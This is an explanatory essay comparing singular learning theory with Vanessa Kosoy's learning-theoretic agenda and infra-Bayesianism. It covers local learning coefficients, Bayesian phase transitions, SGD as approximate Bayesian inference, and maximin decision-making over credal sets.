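# Singular Learning Theory and Infra-Bayesian Agent Design: Whether Shared Talk of Inductive Bias Hides Different Goals

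## Two research programmes that use the same words

Singular learning theory (SLT) and the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) are two mathematical research programmes in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of how models such as neural networks learn from data. The LTA is Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a general theory of intelligent agents. Its best-known part, infra-Bayesianism, deals with agents that must act in a world too complicated for them to model exactly. Researchers in both say they study inductive bias and generalization. But SLT researchers mostly study existing networks, while Kosoy and her collaborators mostly specify agents that nobody has built and prove how well those agents would do.

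### Terms from learning theory

A learner takes in data and returns a rule for prediction or action. The rules it could return make up its *hypothesis class*. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, and ends with a *posterior*, which assigns probabilities given the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling the results so they sum to one.

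Engineers can train a neural network without having to write down a prior. A network has many adjustable parameters, and each setting of them gives one function from inputs to outputs. The *training loss* measures how badly that function fits the training data. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples, calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss on that batch, and makes the change.

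An *agent* chooses actions, and its *environment* responds with observations and usually a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know at the start which environment it faces, so its hypotheses are descriptions of possible environments. Its actions also affect what data it gets.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the data. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The function f(x) = 2x fits, and so does g(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the extra term is zero at all three inputs. A Bayesian learner that starts with a probability of 0.9 for f and 0.1 for g will keep those probabilities, however many more examples it sees at the same three inputs, because both functions fit them equally well. Its inductive bias is its prior, which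 we can read directly. A neural network trained on the three points will also settle on some function, but its preference comes from its architecture and training procedure, and researchers have to investigate to find out what it is.

*Generalization* is performance on cases not used in training. Textbooks usually assume that the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training data. If every input is 1, 2 or 3, then f and g generalize equally well. At input 4, which lies outside the training distribution, f gives 8 and g gives 14, so at most one of them is right.

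Both programmes are concerned with cases like input 4. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), the main position paper on the SLT side, argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. It therefore considers ordinary testing insufficient to assure safety. Kosoy made a related point in an interview with Will Petillo about AI that could defend people against dangerous AIs. Such an AI would need superhuman abilities, and a system that learned by imitating humans would have to "generalize far outside the training distribution" to acquire them. Kosoy thinks it extremely unclear whether the system would remain aligned as it did so.

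### Singular learning theory and Timaeus

Watanabe has worked on SLT for more than two decades. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different probability distributions. Neural networks violate this assumption because many settings can give the same function. Statisticians call such models singular, and Watanabe worked out how Bayesian learning behaves in them. One of his results is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, in which the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures a solution's complexity.

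Most of these theorems concern Bayesian posteriors, whereas engineers train real networks with SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favours. They argue for using SLT anyway because recent experiments have found its ideas "a useful guide" to how internal structure develops in deep learning. The value of SLT for alignment therefore depends on experiments as well as on Watanabe's proofs.

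Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, led the move to apply SLT to alignment and later gave up tenure for it. The organisation Timaeus dates from 22 October 2023, when van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel published *Announcing Timaeus*. *Announcing Timaeus* named two lines of work, SLT and developmental interpretability, which is the study of how structure emerges inside a network during training. In its review of 2024, Timaeus described its agenda as understanding "how training data ultimately gives rise to model behavior". On that account SLT is a *descriptive theory*, to be judged by whether it correctly predicts or explains systems that exist.

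In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) founded a nonprofit called Resolution. Hoogland lists Murfet and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, among the founders and gives a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is backing the work, according to the title of Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution's work extends beyond SLT. Its stated aim is to increase confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that things will go well. Hoogland's post includes the remark that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", which would also fit Kosoy's approach.

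### The learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy worked in software engineering for more than 15 years before moving to alignment. When Filan (2021) interviewed her, she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on existential risk from AI. She set out the LTA in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where the goal is "a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents".

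Kosoy argues that with such a theory, researchers could build models in which they can prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least state well-supported conjectures about it, as cryptographers do about their protocols. Such a proof would reduce the question of whether a real machine is safe to whether the model's assumptions hold for that machine. Kosoy considers this much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which might contain an error. The LTA is in this sense a *constructive programme*, meaning research that specifies a system to be built and proves what it would achieve under stated assumptions.

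The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is named after the tools it uses. Kosoy told Petillo that it is one of many attempts, broadly called agent foundations, to explain mathematically what an agent is, and that it builds on statistical and computational learning theory and neighbouring fields. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

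Most of Kosoy's key problems are defects of AIXI. No computer can run it. It does well on average over the worlds in its prior, but has no guarantee of doing well in the particular world it is in. It can value only what it observes directly. It judges the simplicity of a hypothesis in terms of its own actions and observations, whereas physicists look for simple laws governing particles and fields. Because it is a model of an ideal agent, it gives little help in recognizing real, imperfect agents such as humans.

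Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses the missing guarantee. A world that contains an agent is more complicated than the agent, so the agent's hypothesis class will normally not include the true environment, a problem learning theorists call *nonrealizable*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, presented the theory in 2020. In a summary of the work, adamShimi identifies Diffractor as Alexander Appel. The pair say that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the text and fleshed out the proof sketches. They no longer recommend the sequence to newcomers because its notation is obsolete, and suggest Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

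The LTA is considerably wider than infra-Bayesianism. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy complains that people often conflate the two, and calls infra-Bayesianism "a notable part" of the agenda but not the only one. The agenda includes two other approaches to nonrealizable problems. Kosoy also wants a *frugal universal prior*, one that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world and can be used with feasible computation. Further directions concern agents that form beliefs about computations, and environments with *traps*, transitions that permanently lower what an agent can achieve. Infra-Bayesian ideas recur in several of these directions, which may explain why outsiders confuse infra-Bayesianism with the whole agenda.

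### Where the vocabulary meets

Both programmes grew out of the mathematics of learning, but they overlap more than that shared origin would lead us to expect. One of the research directions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is a rigorous theory of deep learning, "in particular, its inductive biases and generalization properties". Kosoy names SLT there as an interesting approach, although she does not give the direction priority. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues title a section "Inductive Biases Against Alignment", and they cite Kosoy's 2018 essay first among several works when they write that "the problem of generalisation runs through the whole subject". Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to announce Timaeus and co-wrote the SLT position paper, also reviewed a draft of Kosoy's 2023 restatement.

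AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has grouped the two programmes together. Its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the total later passed £27 million, for about 60 projects. The project's call for work on learning, *Learning Theory*, has the motto "Understand how training dynamics and inductive biases shape generalisation."

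The "Generalisation and Inductive Bias" section of the call contains a question from each programme. The SLT question is whether LLCs measured while a network trains can predict later jumps in its capability or honesty. The LTA question is a request for a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets an agent plan optimally in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description. The request also covers calculating Bayesian *regret*, which is the reward an agent loses compared with the optimal policy for the true environment, averaged over the prior.

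The two questions require very different work. A researcher studying the LLC question needs saved copies of a network from various stages of training, a way to estimate the coefficient, and some later behaviour to check the prediction against. A researcher studying the question about the prior has to invent a mathematical object and prove theorems about it, and does not need to train a network. AISI defines inductive biases as preferences that come from sources such as the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the training data. This definition fits the LLC question well but the other question badly, since a prior that a theorist writes down does not come from an optimiser. AISI says it included the question about the prior because it wants alignment proofs to apply to systems that can run on real hardware, and proofs about AIXI-like idealizations do not.

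### The claim that the vocabulary misleads

The contrast within AISI's list suggests a general claim about the two programmes, with three premises.

1. The goals differ. SLT researchers want to explain and predict what neural networks learn from data. Kosoy wants to define what a good agent is and to find algorithms that provably meet the definition.
2. The success criteria differ. A result in SLT succeeds if trained networks behave as it predicts. A result in the LTA succeeds if the theorem is correct, the guarantee is worth having and the assumptions could hold in the real world.
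3. The implied orderings of problems differ. A *problem ordering* is a programme's ranking of which research questions must be answered first. SLT researchers begin with the link between training data and the structure of trained networks, while Kosoy begins with the gaps in AIXI.

Because both groups talk about "inductive bias" and "generalization", people will probably take progress in one programme for progress in the other, and will often be wrong.

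*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* draws a contrast that comes close to the premise that the two programmes have different goals. It calls the more popular way of working an "algorithms-first approach", in which researchers start from an algorithm that might lead to general intelligence and work out how to make it safe. Kosoy takes a "desiderata-first approach", in which researchers state precise criteria that would make any algorithm safe, then look for an algorithm that provably satisfies them. The contrast is between Kosoy's approach and alignment research at large, and SLT fits the algorithms-first description only in part. SLT researchers start from the algorithms in use, but much of their work goes into explaining what those algorithms produce.

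Even if all three premises are true, the inference needs another premise, because people with different goals can share a vocabulary without harm. Thermodynamics is an example, and both programmes appeal to it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues recall that tinkering produced the first steam engines, and that safety required a theory of heat once engineers pushed the engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. Kosoy observes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that it is easier to design an engine with concepts such as heat, work and entropy. The physicist who explained an existing engine and the engineer who designed a new one had different aims, but they meant the same thing by "heat" and could use each other's measurements directly. For "inductive bias" to mislead, the two alignment programmes would have to lack such a common meaning and have little use for each other's results. An LLC measured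 on a real network would have to be of little help to Kosoy in finding the prior she is looking for, and a regret bound proved for an infra-Bayesian agent would have to be of little help to Murfet and Hoogland in understanding what a network has learned.

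## How singular learning theory describes what a network learns

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the parameters of a trained network can move before its loss rises. Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) links this geometric quantity to Bayesian learning. SLT researchers use the link to predict which of several possible solutions a network will learn, and when it will change from one to another.

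### Many parameters, one function

A network with only two parameters, a and b, that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes f(x) = abx. If the correct output is always 2x, every pair whose product is 2 is a perfect solution, such as a = 1, b = 2 or a = 4, b = 0.5. These pairs form a curve, and because they all compute the same function, they fit any data equally well.

Large networks have far more redundancy of this kind. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Neither does changing a unit whose output has no effect on later layers.

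Classical statistics deals with *regular* models. A regular model has no such redundancy, and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, as Wang and Murfet explain in *Patterning* (2026). This matrix records how quickly the model's predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. It is positive definite when the predictions change in every direction. The loss around the best parameters then has the shape of a bowl, and as data accumulate the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the best fit. Statisticians derive the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models, from the same picture. For a model with d parameters and an average loss of L on n examples, the BIC in its simplest form is nL + (d/2) log n, and lower is better. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.)

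For abx, the bowl becomes a valley with a level floor. The classical derivation uses a formula for the bowl's volume that divides by the square root of the product of the curvatures in the different directions. The curvature along the valley floor is zero, so the formula fails. The BIC penalty also counts two parameters, although the data determine only their product.

### The local learning coefficient

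Let w* be the parameters of a trained network, and suppose that no setting close to w* has a lower expected loss on fresh examples from the training distribution. Choose a small number ε and take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Their total volume, V(ε), shrinks to zero as ε does. Watanabe showed that it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The *multiplicity* m is a whole number with a much smaller effect. When m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so half the volume remains if λ is 1 and about 84% remains if λ is 1/4. The lower λ is, the more room there is around w* for parameters that do almost equally well.

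In a regular model with d parameters, λ equals d/2. With suitable coordinates, the extra loss near w* is u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d². For the sum to stay below ε, no coordinate can be larger than √ε, so the volume is proportional to (√ε)^d, which is ε^(d/2). Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically therefore adds 1/2 to λ, while a direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4. For abx near a = 1, b = 2, the loss rises quadratically in one direction and does not change in the other, so λ is 1/2, whereas the BIC would use 1.

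Watanabe's original coefficient describes the best parameters in the whole space, which engineers rarely find. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a local version, the LLC, for whatever solution training reaches. The paper also proved that smooth changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged, a result that *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) restates. Such changes can alter ordinary curvature. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the steepest curvature of the squared error for the network abx is 10 at a = 1, b = 2 and 32.5 at a = 4, b = 0.5. The network computes the same function at both points, and the LLC is 1/2 at both.

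### Free energy and the choice between two solutions

To find the posterior weight of a region U of parameter space, a Bayesian learner adds up exp(−nL_n(w)) times the prior density over all the parameters w in U. Here L_n(w) is the average loss on the n training examples, measured as minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answers. The free energy F is minus the log of this weight. For a small region around a solution w*, Watanabe derived the expansion

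F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows.

The first term is the total loss on the training data, so it grows in proportion to n. The second is a complexity penalty. Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n get almost no posterior weight, because exp(−n × extra loss) is then close to zero. By the volume law, the parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the log of that volume is λ log n. The third term corrects for the multiplicity and vanishes when m is 1. The prior affects only the bounded terms, so any smooth prior that is positive around w* gives the same complexity penalty. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the first two terms are the BIC.

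Now let A and B be two solutions in different regions. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log of the posterior odds in favour of A:

log odds ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

Suppose A's loss is 0.01 higher than B's, but λ is 10 for A and 50 for B. A's worse fit carries a penalty of 0.01n, and B's greater complexity carries a penalty of 40 log n.

| Examples, n | A's penalty, 0.01n | B's penalty, 40 log n | Solution with more posterior weight |
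|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | about even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

The penalties are equal when n/log n = 40/0.01 = 4,000, which gives n ≈ 42,600. The odds shift abruptly from A to B because they depend exponentially on the difference between the penalties. At 42,000 examples the odds are more than 300 to 1 for A, and at 43,300 they are more than 300 to 1 for B. SLT researchers call such a change a Bayesian phase transition. The bounded terms can move the transition. If they favoured A by 10, it would come about 1,100 examples later.

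When two solutions have the same loss, the complexity penalty favors the one with the lower LLC. Watanabe calls this process *internal model selection* because it in effect selects between models inside a single network. Researchers usually describe a solution with a low LLC as simple, but they dispute whether it is simple in the ordinary sense.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to alignment by letting A be a simple, misaligned solution and B the more complex solution the designers intended. Even if the training data correctly reward the intended behaviour, there may be too little data for a Bayesian learner to choose B.

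The solution with more posterior weight does not always predict better. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites Watanabe's result that the leading term of a Bayesian learner's generalization error, measured on new cases from the training distribution, is λ/n. If we apply this to each region separately at n = 10,000, a learner confined to B has an expected extra loss of 50/10,000 = 0.005. A learner confined to A has 0.01 + 10/10,000 = 0.011, where the 0.01 is due to A's worse fit. B would generalize better, yet almost all the posterior weight is on A. The same is true at any n between 4,000 and 42,600.

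### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises on average when the parameters move randomly around w*. They draw settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first part of the exponent gives more weight to settings with a low loss, and the second keeps the draws near w*. Researchers often set β to 1/log n and choose γ to control how far the draws can move from w*. The estimate of λ is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the draws and the loss at w*. When the pull of γ is weak, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, and so about 1/2 to the estimate, while a flat direction adds nothing. These contributions match those in the volume law.

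To make the draws, researchers usually use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes SGD-like steps and adds random noise to each. This can be slow. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, a 2025 paper that proposes a different measure of local volume, reports that such estimators need many passes through the data to settle. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a benchmark for samplers on networks whose true LLC researchers can calculate from a theorem by Miki Aoyagi. Researchers have no true value to check estimates against for large transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Urdshals and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their own estimates are sensitivity to settings such as β and γ, and a likely gap between the estimated and true values.

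### What the estimates have shown

The first experiments, in 2023 and 2024, used small networks. Researchers found sudden transitions in which the LLC rose, first in small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs, and then in transformers. Small language models developed in stages, learning first which word fragments tend to follow one another, then longer sequences, and later more complex skills such as *induction*, which is continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The language model in which Wang and Murfet study the induction circuit has only 3 million parameters.

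In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to an agent. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They predicted from the theory that regret, measured against the best policy the network can represent, would drop suddenly between plateaus, and that the LLC would rise at each drop.

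The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it learned to head for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average LLC was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Stopping training in the second phase would have produced an agent that seeks the corner when the designers wanted it to seek the cheese.

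During the third phase the policy and its regret barely changed, but the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run. We would expect this from internal model selection, since among solutions with equal regret the posterior favours the one with the lowest LLC. Elliott and colleagues interpret the fall as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Tests of the agent's behaviour would not have revealed this change. The experiment supports the theory, but the task is tiny, and the team chose the settings to maximise the number of runs that showed two transitions.

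Urdshals and colleagues measured the largest language models, using checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The true LLC of such a model is unknown, so they checked their estimates against how well the model withstands compression. Storing weights with fewer bits rounds them, and a solution with a lot of room around it should tolerate coarser rounding. A rough argument from the volume law gives the number of bits needed per parameter as (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where ε is the accepted rise in loss. Over a large part of training, the relationship between estimated LLC and compressibility was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98, but the fit excluded the remaining checkpoints.

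In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled around a larger model, a 9-billion-parameter reward model, as part of work on choosing training data to produce a desired structure. They measured how individual training examples affect the model's behaviour but did not report its LLC.

Ji and colleagues raise a serious doubt about estimates at this scale. They studied the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B at 154 points in training, on the task of predicting the right closing bracket. Standard sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws were no longer local. When the pull towards w* was strong enough to prevent this, the draws depended almost entirely on the pull rather than on the loss.

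They therefore kept their own samples inside a region where the predictions hardly changed. In that region, the Fisher information matrix accounted for nearly the whole estimate. At a typical setting, the correction for everything beyond ordinary curvature was 0.032%. The estimate also didn't settle on one value, because it counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, and the count kept rising as the threshold fell.

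Despite these findings, the network is still not regular. Many directions are nearly flat, and d/2 would be a poor measure of its complexity. But researchers could get almost the same local information from the Fisher matrix, without SLT. The compression results do not settle the matter, because Urdshals and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, five times the limit that Ji and colleagues set. Their estimates evidently capture how well a model withstands fairly large disturbances, but it is much less clear whether they approximate the λ of Watanabe's theorems, which concern the limit as ε goes to zero.

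Ji and colleagues also found some support for a link between geometry and function. They estimated an LLC for each of the model's 144 components, then measured how much the predictions changed when they removed each one. The ranking by LLC agreed fairly well with the size of these changes (correlation 0.64), but on brackets in natural text the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

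Watanabe's free energy formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with independent samples, in the limit of very large n. Real training departs from these assumptions. Words in a document depend on one another, and for a network with billions of parameters, the formula's bounded terms might still matter at realistic values of n. Elliott and colleagues say that ignoring the smaller terms is hard to justify theoretically, and treat this as a question for experiment.

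The largest departure from the Bayesian theory is that engineers use gradient descent. A posterior spreads over the whole parameter space and can shift its weight from A to B however far apart they are, whereas SGD follows a single path and has to travel from one to the other. SLT researchers hypothesise that, as training proceeds, SGD tends towards the solutions that a Bayesian posterior would give more weight to as the number of examples grows. Wang and Murfet call this match between SGD and the posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and count the success of their own predictions under SGD as further evidence for it.

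*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) derives part of the link mathematically. It treats the network's parameters as a particle that rolls downhill on the loss while noise from the random batches pushes it around. Late in training, the parameters of real networks drift away from their starting point more slowly than in ordinary diffusion. The paper therefore borrows equations for diffusion through porous material, such as water through soil, with the LLC describing the shape of the pores.

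They then ask what happens if the probability of finding the particle at each point stops changing. The downhill drift and the random spreading must balance, and the probability of finding SGD at w is then proportional to

exp(−γL(w)/D),

where γ now stands for the strength of the downhill drift and D for the strength of the spreading. The Bayesian likelihood of m training examples is exp(−mL(w)), which depends on the same loss. With γ set to 1, raising the SGD distribution to the power mD gives the likelihood, and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior up to a constant. SGD's distribution is therefore a *tempered* version of the posterior, meaning one with its peaks sharpened or flattened. D depends on the LLC and on how quickly SGD can spread through the region, so the tempering reflects which solutions SGD can reach.

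The result rests on strong assumptions. Batches must be large, the learning rate must be small, and SGD must reach a steady state. In the abstract on the conference site, Hennick and De Baerdemacker qualify the steady state with "if it exists" and limit the claim to "vanilla SGD". The theory does not cover Adam and similar optimisers, which adapt the step size for each parameter and which engineers usually use to train large language models.

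D must also be a single number, the same in every direction and roughly constant across the region. The proof that it is the same in every direction is weak. Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that the difference between the true spreading and a uniform one becomes small as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But the spreading itself shrinks at the same rate, so directions with strong noise stay just as strong relative to the others. For D to be roughly constant, the LLC must be about the same throughout the region. The theorem therefore describes SGD within one region and does not settle whether SGD would end up at A or B in the worked example, where the LLCs are 10 and 50.

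Their experiments do compare different groups of solutions, but only for a toy network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, starting from 500 random points. SGD favoured one group of solutions more than the approximate posterior did. After the correction for tempering, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) of 0.009. However, two choices made this agreement easier to obtain. The researchers selected a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory's predictions with the SGD results, and they started their posterior samples from solutions that SGD had found.

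Tests on larger models, including language models with up to 33 million parameters, measured how far the parameters drift over time. The results support slow diffusion, but the tests did not compare SGD with a Bayesian posterior. *Almost Bayesian* thus gives a plausible mechanism for the match that SLT researchers assume between SGD and the posterior, but it falls well short of proving that free energy governs which solution a large network learns.

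### Reinforcement learning and nonrealizable problems

Watanabe's theory deals with prediction from a fixed distribution of data, whereas a reinforcement learner's data change along with its policy. Elliott and colleagues handle this by replacing the loss in the posterior with an estimate of regret, measured against the best policy the network can represent. They reweight each recorded episode according to how likely the policy under consideration would have been to produce it. They then prove a free energy formula of the same form as Watanabe's, with regret in place of loss:

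F ≈ nG_n + λ log n,

where G_n is the estimated regret over n episodes and λ comes from the geometry of the regret function.

The theorem requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The requirement rules out many environments involving chance, since a gambler who wins a lottery earns more than the best strategy would on average. Policies stuck at a local optimum, like those on the first two plateaus in the cheese experiment, must also satisfy a condition on the variance of the regret estimate, which researchers have to check case by case. The theorem also takes the policies that collected the data as given, whereas in training each policy depends on earlier episodes. Elliott and colleagues leave the precise relationship between their posterior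 and SGD as an open problem.

SLT partly covers nonrealizable problems. Some of its results require a parameter setting that reproduces the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues assume this in their theorem relating the LLC to the length of a compressed message. Watanabe's free energy formula can also hold when every hypothesis is wrong, under conditions which imply that all the best parameter settings give the same distribution. If two different distributions are equally good approximations, chance differences in how well they fit n examples typically grow like √n, which eventually exceeds λ log n. Elliott and colleagues cite such an example from Nagayasu and Watanabe, where a larger term enters the free energy.

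Even where the formula holds, it gives only the posterior weight of each imperfect approximation. It gives no upper bound on how much reward an agent could lose by acting on one.

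## How the infra-Bayesian programme specifies an agent

A *regret bound* is an upper bound on the reward an agent loses. Kosoy wants one that holds even when none of the agent's hypotheses describes the real world exactly. Her starting point, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, has no regret bound even in worlds it can describe. Infra-Bayesianism makes bounds possible by changing what a hypothesis is and how the agent acts on it. It also measures regret against a less demanding benchmark, which affects how useful the resulting theorems are.

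### Why AIXI has no regret bound

AIXI does well on average over the computable environments in its prior, but a regret bound has to hold in every one of them.

The simplest case is the *multi-armed bandit*. In each round the agent pulls one of several arms, and each arm pays rewards from its own fixed distribution, which the agent does not know. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the usual definition of regret over N rounds:

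ordinary regret = N · max_x E[r | x] − E[r₁ + … + r_N],

where E[r | x] is the expected reward of arm x in the true environment. The benchmark is a policy that always pulls the best arm. If regret grows more slowly than N, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, and we can say that the agent has learned which arm is best.

Simple algorithms such as UCB achieve this. UCB takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that is larger for rarely pulled arms, and pulls the arm with the highest total. With k arms and rewards between −1 and 1, its ordinary regret after N rounds is at most 8√(kN ln N) + 3k, whatever the reward distributions. For two arms, the bound is about 0.34 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.04 after a million.

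AIXI's hypothesis class rules out any such result because it contains traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two environments. In the first, action A leads to a low reward forever and action B to a high reward forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. If the rewards are 0 and 1 and the agent chooses A with probability q, its expected regret is qN in the first environment and (1 − q)N in the second, so it is at least N/2 in one of them. The agent finds out which environment it is in as soon as it has acted, but it can't undo the action.

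Excluding traps would not be enough to give AIXI a good bound. For example, a terminal might pay a reward only after the agent enters the right n-bit password, but allow unlimited attempts. No mistake is irreversible, and describing the terminal, including its password, takes only slightly more than n bits. Yet the agent may need around 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a trillion for a 40-bit password. Kosoy had hoped for a bound that grows only moderately with the length of the environment's description, but this example shows that no agent can have one for this class.

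### Worlds that do not fit in the prior

The two difficulties so far come from asking for regret bounds over too broad a class of environments. A third, nonrealizability, arises when the true environment is not in the class.

A real agent has to work out what its hypotheses predict, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the agent itself. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy concluded that the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. Any world that contains the agent is also too big. Self-reference is another problem, because if a hypothesis exactly predicted the agent's next action, the agent could look up the prediction and do the opposite.

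Unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so they exclude any world containing a second AIXI. More generally, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this regress with "reflective oracles", idealised devices that answer questions about agents that use the same device. Kosoy objects that all the agents would have to use the same oracle, which would require coordinating their designs in advance.

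If a Bayesian learner's prior includes the true environment, a theorem on the merging of opinions guarantees that its predictions converge to those of that environment. No comparable general guarantee exists when the prior leaves the true environment out. Designers cannot solve this problem by adding every possible environment to the prior. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) cites no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that an agent cannot treat all environments as equally likely, or even treat them all as possible.

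### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Kosoy solves this by letting a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. An infra-Bayesian agent represents this hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. The set allows any behaviour of the odd-numbered bits, including behaviour that no computer could reproduce.

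A Bayesian who tries to do the same by spreading probability over the members of the set ends up with their average, a single distribution that assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. If the agent can compute those probabilities, it has committed to a computable account of bits that may have none. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief" in a world of low computational complexity.

The sets are called credal sets in the older field of imprecise probability, from which Kosoy took the idea. A credal set is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its boundary and every mixture of its members. These requirements cost nothing, because adding the boundary and the mixtures does not change the worst case. If Ψ is the set and f is a quantity such as total reward, the *lower expectation* of f is

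E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

The agent calculates this number for each policy and chooses the policy for which it is highest. This is the *maximin* rule.

Kosoy illustrates the rule with a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No Bayesian prior explains this, because if a correct bet pays $100, the values of the bets on red and black must add up to $100 for either urn. Suppose instead that an agent believes only that the probability of red in the second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. By the maximin rule, a bet on red is worth 0.4 × $100 = $40, and so is a bet on black.

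Such an agent can gain by randomising, which a Bayesian never needs to do. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $50.

An infra-Bayesian agent can still have a prior. If it gives weight w_i to hypothesis Ψ_i, the value of a policy is the weighted sum of its lower expectations, Σ w_i E_{Ψ_i}[f]. The agent averages over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst only within each one. When each hypothesis is a set with a single member, this reduces to ordinary Bayesian decision-making.

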